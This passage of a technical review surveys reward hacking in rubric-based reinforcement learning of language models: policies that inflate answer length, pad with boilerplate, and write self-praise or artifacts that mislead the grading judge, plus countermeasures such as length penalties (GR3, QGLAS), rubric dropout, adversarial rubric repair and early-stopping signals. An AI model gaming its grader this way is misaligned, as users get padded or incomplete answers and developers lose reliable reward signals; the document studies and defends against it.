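Roughly estimated, OpenAI's length penalty would remove most of the HealthBench gain that Mahmoud and colleagues' policy made under their more accurate training judge. The policy's score rose from 21.4 to about 31.9, while its answers to the benchmark grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The adjusted scores would be about 21.0 and 23.3, which reduces the gain from 10.5 points to 2.3. OpenAI's slope may not suit a small Qwen model, but the result fits the ratings from judges without a rubric, which were slightly worse overall for the trained policy.

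Correcting the score for length gives a fairer measure of the policy but doesn't change the policy itself. It was trained on the uncorrected reward, so it still gives users 3,444-character answers.

Correcting scores for length can influence which model a developer releases. If a training run produces several saved versions, the developer can pick the one with the best adjusted score, which will often be an earlier version with shorter answers. But the developer can only choose among versions already trained on the reward, so if all of them omit the advice to seek emergency care, the chosen version will omit it too, however the scores are adjusted for length.

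## Putting length into the training objective

To change how much a policy writes, developers have to include length in the quantity that training maximises. The simplest way is to turn a correction like OpenAI's into the reward itself:

training reward = quality score − c × length

Here c is the penalty per token. Most methods of this kind come from mathematics and programming, where models write out long reasoning before a final answer and a program can check whether that answer is right. Rubrics make the problem harder, because an answer that scores 0.6 is neither right nor wrong.

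### Why a plain deduction favours very short answers

A policy that can't find a better answer can still increase this reward by writing less, which is easier to learn. Suppose c is 0.0005 and the rubric is the one with ten positive criteria worth 1 point each and one negative criterion worth 2. On a hard prompt, an 800-token answer that meets four positive criteria and avoids the fault earns 6/12, or 0.50, and the length deduction of 0.40 leaves 0.10. A 20-token answer that says almost nothing also avoids the fault, so it earns 2/12, loses only 0.01 for length and keeps 0.16. Training therefore favours the shorter answer.

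A smaller length penalty would fix this example, but it doesn't help when the quality scores are equal. Suppose all sixteen answers to a prompt score 0.30. Without the penalty, the policy learns nothing from them. Adding it makes the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the penalty's coefficient, c. The shortest answer then gets the same large advantage whether c is 0.0005 or a hundredth of that, so the policy learns to write shorter answers from prompts where it learns nothing about quality.

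In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) derive the general result that an added length term enters the advantage with a fixed weight, however uninformative the quality scores are. At every weight they tried, answers shortened rapidly and the task reward fell substantially. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes runs in which accuracy collapses as answers shrink, often early in training. Collapse is not inevitable, since tuned length penalties produced usable policies among ODIN's baselines.

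### A charge that starts at a limit

One repair is to leave answers of ordinary length alone. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, does this for mathematics. It gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, then adds a length term:

- 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 beyond that

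With the length term, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. A correct answer at the limit earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns, so training doesn't favor giving up early. Adding the term raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 38 to 41. The term was meant to soften the sudden penalty for answers cut off at the limit, which can punish sound reasoning. It doesn't penalize padding in a 2,000-token answer.

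Results with rubric rewards are mixed. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) rewarded the share of criteria met and found that reasoning and answers grew much longer. A penalty on reasoning that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000 reduced average reasoning length to about 4,000 tokens. But the score on the test CL-bench fell from 24.6 to 20.9, below the model's score of 22.8 before reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, by contrast, a length penalty combined with a rubric reward kept answer lengths within a narrow range.

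### Comparing lengths within a group

A fixed limit ignores how much text a prompt needs. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each answer with others to the same prompt instead. A correct answer receives

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If a group's answers run from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a length term of +0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 1,500 and −0.5 at 2,000. A wrong answer gets the same penalty for being long but no bonus for being short. The Kimi team trains without the length term at first and adds it later, because it can slow early progress.

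This removes the bonus for short wrong answers, but training can still favor them. If every answer in a group is wrong, the long ones lose reward, which puts the short ones above the group's average. When Li and colleagues tried the Kimi term, training collapsed, which they attribute to the lack of a complete gate.

### Charging only correct answers

A gate applies the length term only to answers that have succeeded. Arora and Zanette use one in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

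1 − α × σ((length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of lengths)

Because σ stays between 0 and 1, any correct answer earns more than any wrong one as long as α is below 1. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that applying a length reward only to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than applying it to all answers. The paper's explanation is that when wrong answers also get the length reward, a short wrong answer can earn about as much as a long correct one, which makes the signal to shorten correct answers less clear.

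Arora and Zanette's formula has a weakness of its own, because it divides by the spread of lengths. On an easy prompt the spread may be only about 10 tokens, and an answer 20 tokens over the average is then penalized as much as one 2,000 tokens over on a hard prompt. Li and colleagues compared the formula with cutting answers off at a fixed length, on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems.

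| Training | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Gated term, α = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Gated term, α = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

The cut-off reduced performance on hard problems, while the gated term did so on easy ones. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a model trained with the gated term wrote a single line of working and answered −2i (the right answer is −2 + 7i). Even with a weight of α = 0.01, the gated term lowered the MATH500 score by 11 points. We would expect this if normalisation cancels the weight in groups where every answer is correct, which are common on easy problems.

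Training with a gate can also make some correct answers less likely. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) gave short correct answers the full reward and longer correct answers less. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct, six of them short and worth 1 and six long and worth 0.5, while wrong answers earn 0. The group's average is 9/16, or 0.56, so the long correct answers fall below it and the update makes them less likely. If half the correct answers are long and earn 0.5, this happens whenever more than two thirds of the group is correct.

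Vollmer saw the pattern while training a 10-billion-parameter model. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps. As the policy got better at the training problems, more groups passed the two-thirds mark. By step 78 the score had dropped to 34.3%, and the median response had shrunk from 1,122 tokens to 676. Vollmer's remedy is to set a correct answer's advantage to zero whenever it would be negative. Three later runs on other material used it, but Vollmer did not repeat the failed run, so there is no direct before-and-after test.

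*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) instead compares lengths only among the correct answers, and weakens the comparison on prompts where the policy often fails.

### Why graded scores have no natural gate

All these gates require knowing which answers succeeded. If a developer treats a rubric score above 0.70 as success and deducts 0.10 from long answers above that line, a long answer scoring 0.72 drops to 0.62, while an equally long one scoring 0.69 loses nothing. The policy can then get a higher reward by missing a criterion. Li and colleagues tried several such thresholds with a reward model. Each produced a lower task reward than GRPO without a length term, and answers shorter than the original model's.

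Penalising length only above a score threshold can work if a high score really means success. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains models to judge computer code, penalises a response for length only if it scores at least 0.9 and is long for its group, and at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. This shortened responses and avoided a late fall in reward. A penalty that always applied cut the median response from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens but lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also restricts its length penalty to successful attempts, and reports that it improves generalisation. On open-ended rubrics, responses might rarely reach such a threshold. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run under GPT-4o-mini, the policy's average score from the panel never exceeded 0.38.

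Another option is to define success relative to the group. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a training run that deducts up to 0.25 from the reward of responses longer than 32,768 tokens, but only if their reward is no better than the group's average. Long answers that score above average therefore go unpenalized, even if they contain padding.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combines a relative gate with a general preference for brevity, in a method called Group Relative Length Control (GRLC). A judge compares pairs of answers and scores each from 1 to 5. GRLC then measures how short an answer is, separately for the reasoning and for the final answer:

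shortness = 1 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

NVIDIA's method subtracts the group's average shortness and adds half of each result to the score. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its score is in the top fifth of its group, and the one with the shortest final answer gets the same bonus on the same condition. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. But only these bonuses require a high score. The general length terms apply to every answer, so a poor answer still gains from being short.

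### GR3: scaling the reward by length

Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), the method that Li and colleagues propose, multiplies instead of adding:

new reward = reward ÷ (1 + a × length ÷ group's average length)

An answer that scores zero gets no reward, however short it is. The score of an average-length answer is divided by 1 + a, and no answer, even an empty one, can get more than its full score. With a = 0.33, shortening an average-length answer therefore lowers its reward if the answer loses more than a quarter of its score. Better answers gain more from being shortened, so the incentive to be brief grows gradually with the score.

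The rule works only if rewards are never negative. A HealthBench-style score of −0.12 would move closer to zero as the answer grew, so adding text would raise a bad answer's reward. Ties are also a problem, because if all the answers score 0.30, the rescaled rewards again differ only by length, and normalisation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer has the top reward, but near-ties remain.

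To choose *a*, they imagine an answer with the group's highest reward and average length, and require its rescaled reward to be at least the group's average. They test values of *a* briefly at the start of training and keep the largest one that meets this condition in about 99.9% of groups. They don't require every top-scoring answer to stay above the average, because that is often impossible. If fifteen of sixteen answers tie for the top reward, the longest of them may fall below the average however small *a* is.

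| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 7B reasoning model | 52.4 (13,213 tokens) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B reasoning model | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

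The first two rows use rewards that a program can check, and the last three use a reward model for chat. The chat rows matter most for length exploitation because the chat outputs contain no separate reasoning, so the tokens counted are those a user would read. Plain GRPO nearly tripled the length of Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval answers and lowered its length-controlled win rate. GR3 raised the win rate and added only 122 tokens.

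Li and colleagues suggest that GR3 sometimes beats GRPO because shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. This advantage disappears when a is too large. A smaller reasoning model scored 45.2 on AIME 2024 with a = 0.33, but 34.9 with a = 1.

For chat, the value was far smaller, at 0.00133. An answer of twice the average length then loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average-length one. This tiny penalty still kept answers near their original length, probably because GRPO's normalisation enlarges small differences in reward.

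### How the best answer can end up suppressed

Suppose a developer uses GR3 on a group of four answers, with a = 0.5 and no calibration. The average length is 500 tokens, so GR3 divides the 800-token answer's reward by 1 + 0.5 × (800/500) = 1.8 and the other rewards by 1.4. The last two columns give the distance from the group's average.

| Quality score | Length | Rescaled reward | Distance, quality alone | Distance, rescaled |
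|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 800 | 0.344 | +0.040 | −0.045 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 0.429 | +0.020 | +0.039 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 0.429 | +0.020 | +0.039 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 0.357 | −0.080 | −0.033 |

Training now suppresses the best answer more strongly than the worst. Giving up a lead of 0.02 might be worthwhile to save 400 tokens, but the update also makes an above-average answer less likely in absolute terms, rather than only favoring the 400-token answers.

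Calibration would not have detected this problem, because the condition protects a good answer of average length and this one is longer. An answer that scored 0.62 at the average length would have a rescaled reward of 0.62/1.5, or 0.413, which is above the group's average of 0.390. The longer answer stays above the average only if a is below about 0.13. The value for mathematics, 0.33, would therefore also put it below the average, but the value for chat would not.

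This problem arises because the gaps between graded scores are small. If the three answers above the average counted as successes worth 1 and the fourth as a failure worth 0, the long answer's rescaled reward would be 0.556. That is above the group average of 0.496, so training would still reinforce the long answer.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals occur. They applied GR3 with a = 0.3 to stored rollout groups and counted the answers whose advantage changed sign. They then converted the same scores to zeros and ones in four ways, such as giving 1 to the top half of each group, and counted again.

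| Source of the quality score | Reversals, graded scores | Reversals, zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.08% | 0.10% |
| Judge with a rubric | 18.56% | 0.15% |
| Judge giving one overall mark | 11.54% | 0.66% |
| Average | 11.73% | 0.30% |

With the rubric judge, almost one answer in five changed sign, the highest rate of the three sources. The sources are not strictly comparable, because the reward model's groups came from a policy already trained with GR3 and the others came from policies trained without a length term. Each row compares identical answers, so the differences within a row isolate the effect of grading in finer steps.

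Weng and colleagues trained three more policies with GR3, changing only the advantages whose signs had been reversed. Unmodified GR3 kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training without a length term. Setting the reversed advantages to zero kept 86.8%, flipping their signs back kept 83.6%, and restoring their original values kept 80.0%. The reductions in length were similar, so the reversals account for part of the lost quality.

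### QGLAS: quality first, then length

Weng and colleagues' own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), calculates every advantage from the quality scores before it considers length. It then adds a bonus only to answers that are already above average in quality and shorter than the average of that subset:

new advantage = quality advantage + strength × shortness

Shortness is 0 for an answer at or above the subset's average length and rises to 1 for an answer at half that length or less. Since the method only adds to positive advantages, it can't change an advantage's sign.

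The strength depends on how far apart the scores are. Let S be the gap between the group's top score and its 25th percentile, and let T be the gap between the best and worst scores in the above-average subset. In the main experiments,

strength = S × [0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − T ÷ S)]

with the ratio T ÷ S capped at 1. (If the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation, the strength is divided by it too.) Brevity therefore counts for more when the good answers are nearly tied, and for less when quality separates them clearly.

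In the group of four, the first three answers score above the average of 0.58, and their average length is 533 tokens. Each 400-token answer is 25% shorter than that, which gives it a shortness of 0.5. The 25th percentile of the scores is 0.575, so S is 0.045, while T is 0.02. The strength is 0.021, and the bonus is half of that, 0.0105. The bonus raises the advantage of each 400-token answer from 0.02 to 0.0305 and leaves the other two advantages at 0.04 and −0.08.

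The best answer keeps the largest advantage, and the advantages of the two concise ones grow by about half. If those two had been only 160 tokens long, they would have earned the maximum bonus, and their advantage of 0.041 would have been slightly larger than the best answer's. QGLAS allows such reordering, which in training affected 2% to 3.5% of pairs of above-average answers, mostly pairs with close scores.

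Weng and colleagues trained two models with each method, using a reward model to score quality, and compared settings that shortened responses by about 30%. The gain kept is the improvement over the untrained model, as a share of the improvement from training without a length term. It is averaged over tests of instruction following, hard prompts and creative writing.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: gain kept | Qwen3-4B: shorter by | GLM-4.7-Flash: gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: shorter by |
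|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR3 | 75.5% | 32.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| GRLC | 74.9% | 31.6% | 68.3% | 31.5% |
| QGLAS | 102.0% | 32.4% | 98.4% | 31.9% |

The Qwen result held in each of three training runs, while the GLM figures come from one run per method. A second judge ranked the methods in the same order, and QGLAS also won direct comparisons against both rivals. A fixed-strength version of QGLAS also left every sign unchanged but kept only 82.0% of the gain, so preserving the signs was not enough to achieve these results.

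### What the percentages measure

Creative writing dominates these percentages. Training without a length term raised Qwen3-4B's score there from 16.5 to 48.2, raised its score on hard prompts from 15.6 to 21.0 and lowered its score on instruction following from 29.2 to 26.9. About nine tenths of the net gain comes from the creative writing test, which GPT-4.1 graded. The gain on hard prompts almost disappears under that benchmark's own correction for length (15.0 before training, 16.6 after), so much of the gain the methods were supposed to preserve there may have been a reward for length. QGLAS scores 17.3 on the same corrected scale, which is too close to 16.6 to count as a difference.

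The comparison also doesn't test GR3 as its designers used it for chat. Weng and colleagues set a to 0.3, more than 200 times the 0.00133 that Li and colleagues used, and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Without that division, 0.00133 would have had almost no effect. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, even though Li and colleagues found no loss of quality and Weng and colleagues found a loss of a quarter. Weng and colleagues' results do cast doubt on the calibration rule, because every value they tried passed it, including the highest, 0.6, at which GR3 kept only 45.4% of the gain.

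The most relevant result for rubric training comes from a smaller experiment, in which a rubric judge supplied the quality score for Qwen3-4B. QGLAS shortened responses by 28.2% and kept 99.4% of the gain, with an average score of 26.98 compared with 27.02 without a length term. This is encouraging, but Weng and colleagues did not train GR3 or GRLC with that judge, so nobody knows whether the large gap between the methods would appear with it.

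Their token counts also include the reasoning before the answer. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, most of the growth during training was in the reasoning, although the judge received only the final answer. A 30% saving could likewise come mainly from shorter reasoning, which would make the model cheaper to run but leave the answer just as padded. The GR3 chat results are better evidence on whether the answer itself gets shorter.

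### When the quality score itself is wrong

QGLAS relies completely on the quality score. Suppose half the answers to the acidosis question are like the brief one, which scores 0.78, and half are like the long one, which scores 1.00 because it repeats the patient's blood values and calls the acidosis severe. The brief answers score below the group's average, so they get no bonus, and training makes them less likely. Length only affects the choice among answers that already repeat the blood values.

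GR3 might reverse this. If the long answers are three times as long and a = 0.33, their rescaled reward is 0.669, compared with 0.672 for the brief ones. By Weng and colleagues' definition, every advantage in the group has changed sign, though a doctor might well approve of the change. A reversal is an error only if the quality score was right. But GR3 would have produced the same numbers if the five missing points had been for a vital warning, because it doesn't take into account what the extra text says. Weng and colleagues accept that a badly specified reward is a separate problem that length control doesn't solve.

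Shorter answers should contain fewer errors because they make fewer claims, but those claims aren't necessarily more accurate or relevant. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria.

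## Changing the criteria and detecting exploitation during training

A length term changes how much a policy writes, but the rubric still determines which text earns credit. *Rubric Dropout* gives an example of a rubric that assigns credit badly, taken from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also trained on. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. One sentence is enough to answer it: most often between the ages of 1 and 4, with a peak between 2 and 3.

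The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the answer to use each of two medical synonyms for the injury at least twice. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Only two favour brevity, by asking for a direct statement of the age range and no unrelated details. If all the criteria have equal weight, the one-sentence answer meets 4 of 16 and scores 0.25, while a long answer that fails only the two brevity criteria scores 0.88.

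A perfect judge would give the same scores, so a developer who wants different scores has to change the criteria or the way the reward uses them. Failing that, the developer can watch for signs that the model has started to exploit the rubric and stop training when they appear.

### Adding criteria against padding

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used a rubric method called RIFL to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Models learned to write odd artifacts and verbose evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judge into giving undeserved credit. The researchers added fixed criteria to the rubrics to penalise such faults. When they removed these criteria, the artifacts and overlong answers came back.

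This evidence is qualitative and includes no artifact counts or average lengths. It suggests that a few general criteria can suppress a fault developers have already seen, but it doesn't show how much shorter the answers become.

The effect of a criterion against overlong answers depends on how the reward combines it with the other criteria. If the reward is the share of criteria met, failing one of 16 lowers it by only a sixteenth. He et al. got better results with an all-or-nothing reward, which is given only if the answer meets every criterion. Training with it led to an average score of 58.1 on their benchmark, compared with 53.6 for the fractional reward, although the fractional reward did better in one of the three categories. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer that fails only the length criterion gets no reward. Meeting one more easy criterion also adds nothing unless the answer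 meets all the others.

That rule would not work on the nursemaid's elbow rubric. If no answer in a rollout group met all 16 criteria, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. All-or-nothing rewards suit short lists of firm requirements, such as a user's instructions, better than long lists of desirable facts.

Mahmoud and colleagues raise the main objection to negative criteria, which is that faults are harder to list than merits. A general criterion such as "stays on topic" covers many faults at once, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion. It also affects training only if some answers in a group pass and others fail, so developers need to add it before every answer is padded.

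Adding a negative criterion helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but removing negative criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### Warning the writer and the grader

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, put some prohibitions in the prompts instead. Their policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes research plans. A frozen copy of the same model grades each plan against ten criteria that another model extracted from a published paper. The policy's prompt forbids verbose phrasing and self-praise, such as claims that the plan meets some requirement. The grader's prompt warns it not to be fooled by such claims and tells it to list the plan's weaknesses first.

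The grader also applies seven general guidelines to each criterion. They require, among other things, that the relevant part of the plan be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. A plan that violates any guideline loses the point for that criterion, so merely mentioning a topic should not earn it.

Goel and colleagues tested the guidelines on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, its plans satisfied 29.7% of the criteria after training with the guidelines and 19.8% after training without them. Claude applied the same guidelines when grading, so the policy trained with them was likely to score higher. But judges who compared the plans without a rubric preferred that policy's plans in 69% of comparisons. Nobody measured the separate effect of the instructions against verbosity and self-praise.

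Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues set a strict limit of 750 words. They subtracted 1, the highest reward a plan can get, from the reward of any plan over the limit. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

The word limit stopped the plans from growing, but they still became more complicated, since the policy could fill the available space with steps that a researcher would not need. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of comparisons. On feasibility, which meant avoiding unnecessary steps and complexity, the trained model won only 36%. During training, the cost-efficiency scores from the policy's own grader rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4 fell. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120, and later plans contained more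 unnecessary details, so Goel and colleagues kept the version from step 100.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B with the full rubric, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy's answers to separate test prompts. They did not train with the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much per token.

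On HealthBench Hard, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The reward on the medical training prompts averaged 98% late in the run, so it had almost no room to rise.

The researchers argue that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" once, it earns that point at every later step and on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion. With dropout, the reward leaves out a new random share of the criteria at each step but always keeps at least three. All the answers in a rollout group share the same selection, because otherwise two identical answers could get different rewards. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout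 requires no extra judging.

Dropping criteria at random does little about a criterion that rewards padding, as the acidosis rubric shows. Suppose each training step drops three of the seven criteria. The long answer beats the brief one only because it repeats the patient's blood values and notes that the acidosis is severe. Both of those criteria drop out in 5 of the 35 possible selections, or one step in seven on average. On the other steps, the long answer still scores higher. The criteria for the correct dose and formula drop out just as often.

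More generally, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies every answer's expected lead over its group by 1 − f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The average incentive keeps its direction and only the noise changes. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points through a single criterion, and another leads by 6 points through six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. The first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism. It would have much less effect on learning to write text that satisfies many criteria at once.

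The table gives the reference judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Task | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

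The largest gain, in science with the 8B model, came mainly from criteria that require analysis. With half the rubric dropped, the share of comparison criteria that the answers met rose from 41.9% to 55.9%, while the share of criteria requiring an example rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

The medical gains are less certain. The researchers ran the 4B medical training with 50% dropout twice. The table shows the first result, 26.2, but the second run averaged 23.1, about the same as training without dropout. The 3-point difference between these identical runs is larger than the medical gain at 8B. Almost every other setting had only one run.

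Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy with half the criteria dropped lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The training judge's false credit remained common, falling from 37.3% of criteria to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 in science, ten points above the late average with dropout, although picking the highest of many test scores slightly inflates that peak.

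*Rubric Dropout* does not report answer lengths for the policies trained with dropout, so the effect on length is unknown. Without dropout, every science answer ran to the generation limit late in training. The policies trained with dropout kept more varied wording, which is consistent with less reliance on templates but does not show that their answers were shorter.

Dropping too many criteria hurts, because the remaining ones no longer cover what makes an answer good. In medicine with the 8B model, dropping any share from 20% to 50% worked at least as well as dropping none, while dropping 60% scored slightly worse. The researchers also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ. It scored 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and had the highest rate of false credit. The researchers suggest that the extra weight falls on the criteria the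 policy is learning to exploit.

### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same text. Three of the criteria on nursemaid's elbow concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, a paragraph about that age can still earn credit.

A variant called Block Dropout sorts criteria with similar wording into blocks before training and drops each block as a unit, so the three criteria would disappear together about half the time. In a small check on eight science prompts, dropping half the criteria individually removed only about 20% of the variation in reward within a group, because the remaining criteria overlapped with the missing ones. The researchers estimate that dropping whole blocks removes about 30%.

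In the main comparison, Block Dropout raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points on both tasks and at all three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain, for medicine at 4B, comes from comparing the second run of each method. In the first pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

Grouping can leave the reward with nothing that favours a short answer. For example, the two brevity criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric form their own block, so they drop out together. *Rubric Dropout* mentions exempting chosen criteria from dropout as an untested extension. Criteria against padding would be obvious candidates, because they are heavily outnumbered by criteria that reward extra text.

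### Rewriting rubrics during training

Dropout can't add a missing penalty. One way to find missing penalties is to examine what the policy writes during training and revise the rubric accordingly. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 paper by Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, develops criteria during training by comparing answers. *DR Tulu*, also from 2025, trains an agent for long research tasks with evolving rubrics. Wang and colleagues cite the first for its dynamic rubrics and the second for its negative constraints, and describe both as ways to reduce reward hacking.

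These methods partly answer the objection that bad behaviour is hard to list. Nobody has to predict every fault before training, but a person or model still has to recognise faults when they appear. A model that compares a padded answer with a concise one might rate the padded one as more complete, then write new criteria that reward the extra material.

Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and policy change together, they can form a feedback loop. The criteria may also drift from their original purpose, and the outcome depends heavily on the evaluator. A changing rubric also makes training harder to monitor, because a reward of 0.6 at step 400 may not mean the same as 0.6 at step 100. A developer would need a fixed test outside the rubric to tell whether answers were improving.

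### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the question is what the capital of France is. The bad answer is that the capital is Paris, in Asia, which gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the name.

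An attack counts as successful if the judge gives the answer the full score and a separate quality judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The criteria also must not overlap, which should reduce the near-duplicates that Block Dropout works around. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

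Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the sample answers used for the repair were not written to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so the attempts at exploitation account for much of the gain. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

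The attack search can miss padding. It looks for defective answers that get full marks, but a policy can exploit a rubric by adding boilerplate that raises its score from 0.4 to 0.5. The search also catches padding only if the quality judge treats unnecessary length as a serious defect. A judge that favours thorough answers might not, and the rubric would then stay unchanged.

### With and without the rubric in view

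A developer who cannot fix the reward can still stop training before the exploitation gets worse. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it tends to rise until the end of training. A panel of stronger judges can show when quality peaks, but it is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge.

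The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its prompt. It then computes how probable it finds the same answers with the rubric in view and with only the question:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, since these answers are more probable when the rubric is visible. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two thirds as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.2, that ratio rises to 82%, and the policy has learned to write more as if it could see the criteria.

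This only makes sense if the answers written with the rubric in view stay good throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs under GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, far above the 0.38 that the policy reached without seeing the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75, which is not very surprising, because many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain.

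Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap narrowed at first and then stalled or widened again. In the medical run it was closest to zero at step 250, when the panel's reward peaked. The timing also matched for the 14-billion-parameter policy, but for the 32-billion one the gap was closest to zero 75 steps before the reward peaked. Choosing the version with the smallest gap would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for relying on the training judge. The gap also correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs, but since both rose through most of training, the timing of the peaks is better evidence.

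Length doesn't seem to explain the result. The formula averages over tokens, and the gap stalled in the runs where answers grew most.

Early stopping helped only a little because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak. It could help much more in a run like the science baseline in *Rubric Dropout*, which lost more than 20 points, but nobody has tested the gap on that run.

The gap's more serious limitation is that it measures a policy only against the rubric, so it can show that the policy has stopped getting closer to the rubric but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate training judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training. A developer who followed it would have kept training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's shorter medical answers.

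### Dating exploitation from training logs

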